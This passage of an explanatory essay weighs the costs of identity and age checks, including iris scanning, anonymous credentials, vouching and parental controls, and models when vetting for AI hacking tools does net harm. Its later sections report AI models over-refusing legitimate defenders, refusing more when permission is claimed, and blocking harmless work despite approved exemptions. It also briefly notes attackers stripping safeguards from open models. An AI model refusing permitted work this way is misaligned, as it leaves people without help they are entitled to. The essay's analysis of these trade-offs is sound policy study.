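If *f* were one in a trillion, a newcomer joining 12 million others would have about a one in 83,000 chance of being wrongly turned away. With 8 billion people enrolled, a newcomer's risk would be 0.8%, and the system would already have wrongly turned away about 32 million people. This value of *f* is only an illustration, but any system that must ensure that each person enrols only once has this problem, whereas an age check never has to compare one user with all the others.

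Regulators' decisions have excluded more people from World than the limits of its mathematics. Spain's data-protection authority ordered a halt to scanning in March 2024. In January 2025 Brazil's authority barred the company from rewarding people for scans with cryptocurrency, because it said payment undermines free consent. That May, Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The objections are serious, since nobody can replace an iris if its code leaks. The rewards also appeal most to poor people, who may be the most willing to sell their verified accounts. In May 2023 the news site CoinDesk reported that buyers in China were paying for accounts verified in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. World has since added a check that compares the user's face with the picture taken at the Orb.

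### Designs that let more people in

The EU app, personhood credentials and World all protect people who distrust websites. People who cannot meet an issuer's requirements remain locked out unless enrolment changes or they have a way to skip it.

| Design | Helps people without an accepted document? | Helps people without a smartphone? | Main weakness against fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent issuers | Yes, if a bank, insurer or school already knows them | Rarely | The laxest issuer sets the standard |
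| Check in person | Only if staff may accept weaker evidence | Yes, if they leave with a card or code | Forged papers, dishonest staff |
| Vouching | Yes | Yes, if they can do it in person | False or paid vouchers |
| One-time proof on a shared device | Depends on who hands it out | Yes | Resale to a minor |
| Parents' settings on a child's device | Yes; adults prove nothing | Yes | Children use another device |
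| Human appeal | Yes, if reviewers may accept other evidence | Only by phone or in person | Persuasive impostors, stolen files |

Allowing several issuers is the easiest change to make to a credential system. Lueks and colleagues assume that banks and health insurers could act as issuers alongside governments, since they already know their customers' ages. The European Commission plans a list of trusted proof-of-age providers, which it will admit only after checking that they meet common requirements. This vetting addresses the worst danger, that minors will all use the one careless issuer, but it may also exclude small charities that know people without bank accounts. Small issuers can also weaken privacy. If a site can see who issued a proof, and a refugee shelter has issued only 200, the site knows the visitor is one of 200 people. A proof that shows only that some issuer on the list signed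 it would avoid this.

Login.gov, the US government's shared login service, already lets people finish an identity check by showing a document to a clerk at thousands of post offices. This helps people who have shaky hands or no camera, and blind people whom a selfie check would reject. It also makes fraud harder, because an attacker has to appear in person for each identity. It does little for someone with no identity document unless the clerk is allowed to accept other evidence, such as a benefits letter.

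Vouching can help people who have no documents, but experience in India shows how easily officials can leave it unused. When Aadhaar enrolment began, a person without papers could join if an approved "introducer" vouched for them. According to official figures released in 2015, only about 219,000 of 835 million numbers, or 0.03%, were issued this way. This may be partly because most people had some document to show, but the scheme also depended on approved introducers being present and willing. To limit fraud, an issuer can cap the number of people each person vouches for, as Canada does at polling stations, where a voter may vouch for only one other. It can also record who vouched, to trace repeated false claims to their source. A cap of one would be far too low for a social worker with 30 teenagers in care, so institutions need a higher limit and an audit.

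A one-time proof suits people who rely on a library computer. In 2019 companies planned to sell over-18 codes in British newsagents, where cashiers would have judged the customer's age as they do for cigarettes. The government abandoned the age-check law that October, before it took effect, so nobody knows how many people would have used the codes. Adults can resell these codes or give them away. But if each code works only once, an adult has to supply a teenager with a new one for each visit, whereas an adult who sets up a credential on the teenager's phone has to help only once. Lueks and colleagues also cite Australian research in which people were far more comfortable with single-use age tokens than with software that tracks behaviour, which only 16% accepted.

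Parental controls on a child's phone are the only design in the table that doesn't require adults to prove anything, so an adult with no document, no bank account and an old phone is unaffected. Google's Family Link and Apple's Screen Time let a parent block apps and websites, and can prevent the child from installing a VPN. But in one American survey cited by Lueks and colleagues, only about 47% of parents fully used the controls on their children's phones. In another survey, 60% of parents who used none said they trusted their children to make good decisions. There is also little evidence that the controls help. An internal Meta study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents found that supervision tools inside its apps hardly affected compulsive use, although it did not test whether device settings keep children off adult sites.

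Parental control can also reintroduce document checks. Roblox, a gaming platform, asks a parent for a government ID or a credit card before linking the parent's account to a child's (Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues, 2026, *Children Are Not the Enemy*). Since March 2026 Brazil has required social media accounts of under-16s to be linked to a legal guardian. Lueks and colleagues note that official documents in many countries rarely record who a child's parent or guardian is, so a grandmother raising a child informally may be unable to prove her role. Some teenagers also have good reason not to involve a parent, such as a gay teenager looking for support. Ramokapane and colleagues object more generally that bans and monitoring treat the child as the problem and leave harmful products unchanged. This argument is strong for social media but weaker for pornography, which they accept should be closed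 to children.

Appeals to a human reviewer help people whom the other designs fail, provided that the reviewer can change the result. The Discord theft shows the risk, because the stolen IDs belonged to people who had been in touch with staff. Reviewers need to see evidence that software cannot read, and a company that keeps it builds up a collection of its most sensitive cases. A reviewer could instead look at the document on a video call and record only the decision. This would make it harder to catch a reviewer who takes bribes, so the company might have a second person watch a random sample of calls.

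### A ranking, and the risk of unequal tiers

Lueks and colleagues rank the age-check designs by comparing how well they work with how much harm they do. They argue for accepting slightly less reliable methods that do much less harm, because people can get around strict and mild systems alike with a VPN or help from a willing adult.

| Preference | Design | Reason | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Parental controls on the child's device | Very few side effects; no identity data leaves the device | Works only where parents are engaged and able |
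| Second | A check that runs on the user's own device, which tells sites only that she is old enough | The face or document stays on the device | Sites cannot confirm what the device reports |
| Third | A wallet credential with zero-knowledge proofs | Sites get real proof; works on desktop computers too | Technically complex; needs true unlinkability |

They advise against checks in which an outside company verifies the user when she opens a site, because that company usually learns which site she is visiting. Most checks now used on adult sites work this way.

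The ranking also suits people whom checks exclude, since its first choice puts no barrier in front of adults. However, the top two choices give Google and Apple more power, as the researchers acknowledge, and may endanger independent operating systems. Where criminal law forbids giving minors certain material, as with pornography in Germany, the researchers conclude that parental controls, the option that excludes the fewest adults, are not enough by themselves and that a credential is the minimum.

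In those cases they warn of a multi-tiered system. A German citizen with an electronic ID could prove her age with almost no loss of privacy. A foreign visitor might have to upload a passport scan to a company like IDScan. A person without papers might not get in at all. Fallbacks are meant to reduce exclusion, but they can create the middle tier by letting people in on worse terms.

One way to remove the tiers is to offer the fallback when the credential is issued. The German's electronic ID, the visitor's foreign passport and a social worker's word to a post office clerk could all be accepted as evidence for the same anonymous credential. Websites would then receive the same proof from all three people and could not treat them differently. The clerk would still see the visitor's passport, but only once, and no website would need a copy. Lueks and colleagues want legislators to explicitly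 require selective disclosure and both kinds of unlinkability, because a phrase such as "data minimisation" leaves room for invasive designs. The same law could list the kinds of evidence that issuers must accept, which would give the person without papers a claim she could enforce.

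## When shutting people out weakens the protection

A check may be unfair to the people it shuts out, and shutting them out may also make the check less effective. These claims need different evidence, and a check can be unfair without being less effective. For example, a ticket site treats a blind customer unfairly when its CAPTCHA turns her away, but this doesn't let in more bots. But if an AI company's identity check turns away a hospital's security engineer, attackers may get into a system that the engineer would have fixed.

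According to Lueks and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines for online platforms have separate criteria for whether an age check resists circumvention and whether it disadvantages or excludes some users. A platform can therefore fail on fairness even if no child can get past its check.

### Adding up the harm

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, warned of an unfavourable "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction reduces legitimate use more than misuse. Detecting one requires weighing harm as well as counting users, because a single misuser may do far more damage than a single legitimate user prevents.

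The check prevents harm of *H* × *s* × *h*, where *H* is the number of would-be misusers, *s* is the share of them the check stops, and *h* is the harm each would do. Misusers who do the same harm with another tool don't count as stopped.

Now let *D* be the number of people who would have prevented harm, *e* the share of them the check excludes, and *v* the harm each would have prevented. Only harm that nobody else would have prevented counts. If a second researcher would have found the same flaw a day later, *v* is close to zero for the first. Finally, let *K* be the number of people displaced to worse services and *m* the extra harm to each of them. The check does net damage when

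(*D* × *e* × *v*) + (*K* × *m*) > *H* × *s* × *h*

Suppose 1,000 people would each do 50 units of harm by using an AI model for hacking, and an identity check stops 10% of them. The check prevents 5,000 units of harm. Suppose also that 20,000 defenders would each use the model to prevent 2 units of harm, and the check excludes 15% of them. Excluding them allows 6,000 units of harm. The check therefore does more harm than good, even if none of the misusers it stops switch to another tool, and even though the average misuser does 25 times as much harm as the average defender prevents.

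A small change to any one assumption reverses the result.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Value at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers (*H*) | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share stopped (*s*) | 10% | 12% |
| Harm by each (*h*) | 50 | 60 |
| Defenders (*D*) | 20,000 | 16,667 |
| Share excluded (*e*) | 15% | 12.5% |
| Harm prevented by each (*v*) | 2 | 1.67 |

None of these changes is larger than a fifth, and nobody knows the real values that precisely. If each of the six values could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the added harm could be anywhere from about a fiftieth of the prevented harm to 77 times as much. So anyone who is certain that a check like this does net good or net harm is guessing at several numbers.

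The condition is more useful for comparing designs, because the designer mainly controls *s* and *e*. In the example, misusers threaten 50,000 units of harm in total, and defenders could prevent 40,000. Lowering *e* by one percentage point therefore prevents 400 units of harm, and lowering *s* by one point allows another 500. If human review of failed IDs cut *e* from 15% to 10%, total harm would fall as long as *s* dropped by less than four points. If *s* dropped by one point, to 9%, the check would prevent 4,500 units and add 4,000, a net reduction of 500.

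### Compared with what?

The result also depends on what the company would do without the check. The example compares the check with giving the model to everyone, but Anthropic at first refused to release Mythos to the public. The next table adds the option of withholding the model, assuming that this stops the same 10% of misusers because the rest have other tools.

| Policy | Harm misusers attempt | Harm defenders prevent | Harm left over |
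|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Identity check | 45,000 | 34,000 | 11,000 |
| Withheld from everyone | 45,000 | 0 | 45,000 |

The identity check is slightly worse than open access but far better than withholding the model. People who disagree about vetting are often comparing it with different alternatives, so both sides can be right.

Another limit of the condition is that it treats the number of misusers as fixed. *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) uses a game-theory model in which attackers and defenders copy whichever strategy has been giving better results. A defender under attack does better by defending as long as the cost is below *p* × (*b* + *w*), where *p* is the chance that the defence works, *b* the benefit of not being breached and *w* the loss from a successful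 attack. In one setting these are 0.26, 0.79 and 0.98, so defending is worthwhile up to a cost of 0.46.

The defence in that setting costs 0.20. If a check added enough fees and paperwork to push the cost above 0.46, defenders would do better to give up. An attacker's expected reward would then rise from 0.67 to 0.90, against a cost of 0.41 for attacking. Exclusion would therefore attract more attacks as well as leave existing ones unanswered. These numbers come from a theoretical model, not a real network. The practical implication is to pay the costs of a small group of defenders who always use strong protection, which worked better in the model than relying on their commitment alone.

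### What the cases have measured

Nobody has measured every term of the condition for any one check. The table shows how excluding people could make each check less effective at its purpose, and which terms have evidence.

| Check | How exclusion could defeat the purpose | Measured | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints in ration shops | It denies food to the people the scheme exists to feed | Grain saved and grain lost | Harm from each lost kilo |
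| CAPTCHAs | Hardly at all, since blind visitors don't keep bots out | How often blind people and software solve the puzzles | How many bot operators give up, and the harm they would have done |
| Device attestation | Customers may switch to a phone that passes but is less secure | The fall in verdicts when Google tightened its rules | Attackers stopped; customers who switch |
| Facial age estimation | Little on websites; at the British border it may shut out the children it should protect | Error rates by age, sex and region | Harm from each error |
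| Age checks on adult sites | Visitors may move to sites without checks | Adults' hours that stopped or moved | The same for children; extra harm on the other sites |
| Age prediction in chatbots | Wrongly flagged people may move to a less careful chatbot | One reported rate of missed minors | Adults wrongly flagged, and where they go |
| Identity checks for AI hacking skills | Defenders fix fewer flaws | Flaws that approved users found and fixed | Misusers stopped; defenders refused |
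| Anonymous credentials | People without one may end up on riskier sites | Very little, because few are in use | Almost every term |

A check can pass this test and still be unjustified, as CAPTCHAs show. Blind visitors prevent no harm to the site, so *v* is zero, and if nobody moves to a worse service, *K* is zero too. A CAPTCHA then passes if it stops a single harmful bot, even if it shuts out a million people. Google's audio puzzle may also stop few bots, since software now solves it more often than people do. Such a puzzle is unfair and gives little protection for the burden it imposes, which is a strong enough case against it without claiming that shutting people out helps the bots.

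The ration scheme exists to feed people, so the harm to those it excludes counts directly against any savings. In the first month, Jharkhand's supply cuts took 66 kg from leakage for every 34 kg they took from families. The cuts therefore did net damage that month if losing a kilo harms a family more than 1.9 times as much as a stolen kilo harms the scheme. Over the four months, the split was 51 to 49 and the break-even figure was only 1.04. Anyone who thinks hunger is clearly worse than theft should conclude that the policy as Jharkhand ran it did more harm than good.

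The calculation for American adult sites is similar. Of every 100 hours that Brown and colleagues tracked, people stopped spending about 10 and moved another 10 to unrestricted sites. If children responded in the same way, the blocks would do more harm than good only if an hour on an unrestricted site were more than twice as harmful as an hour on the blocked one. That seems unlikely for ordinary pornography but not for sites that carry violent or illegal material. The data cover adults, so applying them to children is a guess.

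### How much harm does an excluded defender prevent?

Identity checks for AI models are the checks most likely to weaken protection by shutting people out, and the evidence on *v* is mixed. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source software maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a blog post for the security company VulnCheck, counted 26,153 findings in September. Only 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger, which marked 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed.

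On either count, people find flaws so much faster than they fix them that one more researcher scanning the same popular projects may prevent hardly any harm. Companies that repair their own code are much faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So *v* is probably higher for an engineer who can change her own employer's systems than for a freelancer who sends reports to volunteers. Even if the engineer is shut out, the loss is only the difference between the restricted model and the public one she can still use.

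There is no published figure for *e*, but researchers have measured how often models refuse defenders who have no special access. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 requests from American student teams defending live systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of all the requests and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. The models refused more often when students wrote that they had permission (21.8%) than when they did not mention it (11.6%). Removing those statements from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%.

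These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But SC Media (2026) relayed more than 30 complaints from April alone about Claude blocking apparently harmless work. One was that the model ignored exemptions Anthropic had already approved, so even a vetted defender can count towards *e*.

The finding about permission strengthens the case for identity checks. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat a claim of permission as a trick, which is unnecessary once the company has confirmed it. Vetting can therefore reduce wrongful refusals for people who pass, even while it shuts out others.

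### Who gives up first

A check also screens people by being a nuisance. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, analysed this for welfare payments and used the term "ordeal" for a requirement that is purely a nuisance. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another only 10. If the effort of applying reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units, the second won't apply and the first still gains 89. The effort is wasted, but the money goes to the person who needs it more.

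This works only if the burden deters the wrong people more than the right ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser concluded that the burden must be substantially greater for impostors than for intended recipients, and that any workable set of rules will still miss some impostors and refuse some recipients. Under the net-harm condition, however, a check can do some good even if it deters defenders slightly more often than misusers, as long as the misusers threaten more harm in total than the defenders could prevent. In the worked example, a check that excluded 15% of defenders needed to stop only 12% of misusers.

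For AI hacking tools, checks that are merely inconvenient probably deter defenders more than criminals. A criminal who expects to earn $20,000 from a break-in will put up with $300 of fees, equipment and lost time, but a volunteer who maintains a free program and earns nothing from it may not. Losing anonymity, however, worries someone who could go to prison much more than it worries most defenders. A company that wants to screen well should keep the part of the check that makes users accountable and remove the parts that require money, a suitable camera or patience.

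Making the burden heavier may not help. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, a study of an Indonesian cash-transfer programme, found that having to apply can lead people to sort themselves by choosing whether to apply. But waiting times would have had to triple, to nine hours or more, before the study could detect any further sorting. Smaller increases could simply take up more of applicants' time.

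Nichols and Zeckhauser also described a way to screen without a burden, by giving help in a form that impostors value less. In their example, the government pays $5,000 to people who report an income of $1,000. Genuine recipients spend $2,000 of their money on basic housing, while impostors with $9,000 of hidden income live somewhere better. If the government instead gives $3,000 in cash and $2,000 worth of basic housing, genuine recipients are no worse off and impostors benefit less. Delivering finished patches instead of model access works the same way, because a thief values the patches much less than a hospital does.

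### Giving defenders a head start

Ee and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, argued that AI companies focus too much on keeping attackers out and too little on getting tools to defenders. They proposed differential access, or shaping who can use advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage. Under their proposal, companies would promote access to low-risk abilities, even by publishing the model. They would manage access to riskier ones, giving vetted defenders more freedom, and deny access to the most dangerous by default while still finding some defenders to help.

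Their sample tiers would give operating system makers nearly unrestricted use. Smaller security firms and researchers could write code that demonstrates a flaw, but not plan a full attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary safeguards. The report warns that strict rules can create an "offensive overhang", in which attackers already use abilities that defenders cannot get. In the condition, this is a high *e* and a low *s*.

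The balance of benefit and harm can depend heavily on which defenders the check admits. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 defenders in the worked example prevent 30 units of harm each because millions of people use their software, and the other 19,000 prevent about half a unit each. The total is still 40,000 units. If the company admits all of the first group and wrongly excludes 15% of the rest, those exclusions add only 1,500 units of harm instead of 6,000. The check now does net good and protects the public well, but it shuts out almost as many people as before and still treats thousands of applicants unfairly.

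Ee and colleagues recognise that tiered access can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. Water utilities, schools and clinics are attractive targets and often cannot afford even basic security. Ee and colleagues suggest reaching these organisations through suppliers whose products protect many customers. For the most dangerous models, they suggest that a government or company run simulated attacks for other organisations, so that a school could learn its weaknesses without holding an account.

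Existing schemes have followed only part of this advice. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from IAPS, a think tank where Ee used to work, says that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appear less involved in the companies' programmes. It adds that the companies cannot see the whole threat, partly because they lack the government's classified intelligence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, says that the benefits go to defenders who can access, afford and operate the best systems, and that access can be revoked.

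The condition also depends on what it takes to operate these systems. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that many hospitals and utilities lack the staff to use a powerful model even if a company gives them one. Such a hospital loses little protection when it is excluded, because it could not have done much with the access. But it remains exposed, and lowering *e* would not help it. Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments pay for tools built for such places and for engineers to install them, which would raise *v*.

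### Casual misuse and borrowed time

Defenders of leaky checks reply that these can still put off people who would misuse a service on impulse, and delay the rest.

How much it helps to stop impulsive misusers depends on how much harm they would do. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 misusers in the worked example are impulsive and would do 10 units of harm each, while 100 are determined and would do 410 each. The average is still 50. If the check stops half of the impulsive group and none of the determined one, *s* is 45%, but the check prevents only 4,500 units of harm, less than the 5,000 it prevented when it stopped 10% of everyone. For hacking, *s* therefore has to be weighted by harm. Pornography may be the opposite case, because the children who are easiest to stop are also the youngest, whom it probably harms most. An age check that misses many children can therefore be worthwhile even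 when a check that misses the same share of hackers is not.

The argument about time applies better to AI models. Ee and Kraprayoon put the lag between the leading models and openly available ones at about eight months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window" that will close once attackers can easily get the same abilities. Suppose the figures in the worked example are monthly, and the check stops 40% of misusers until open models catch up and none afterwards. It prevents 20,000 units a month and adds 6,000, so after eight months it is 112,000 units ahead. From then on it only adds 6,000 a month, so if the company left it in place, the gain would be gone in about 19 more months.

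A check that only gains time should therefore have a date for relaxing it, or at least a rule for doing so based on what open models can do. Anthropic's widening of access between April and October fits this reasoning, although each new model starts another period of temporary protection.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, doubts that there is much of a window. Defenders far outnumber attackers, control the software under attack and can test it before release. Attackers can also strip the safeguards from open models, which are only months behind company-run ones. Saxe expects few attackers to rely on company-run models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them, and so favours wide access with monitoring. On this view, *D* is large and *s* is close to zero in the condition.

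Saxe is right that *s* may be small, but some attackers use company-run models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and fraud. These case studies can't show what share of misusers the company caught, or how many of those it banned carried on with an open model.

An AI company could get better evidence by introducing an identity check for a random half of its new customers and comparing how often each half triggers its misuse alarms. It could also count how many banned users return under another name. To test whether a check has usefully delayed attackers, researchers could list the software flaws that vetted users found, wait until an open model matches the restricted model, and run the open model against the software versions people are using by then. If it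 can still exploit most of the flaws, the delay achieved little, however many patches have been released.

The share of defenders excluded would be the easiest term to estimate, because the company already has the email addresses of the people it refused. It could offer a random sample of them a video call with a human reviewer to learn how many were genuine defenders, then ask those defenders which tools they had used instead.
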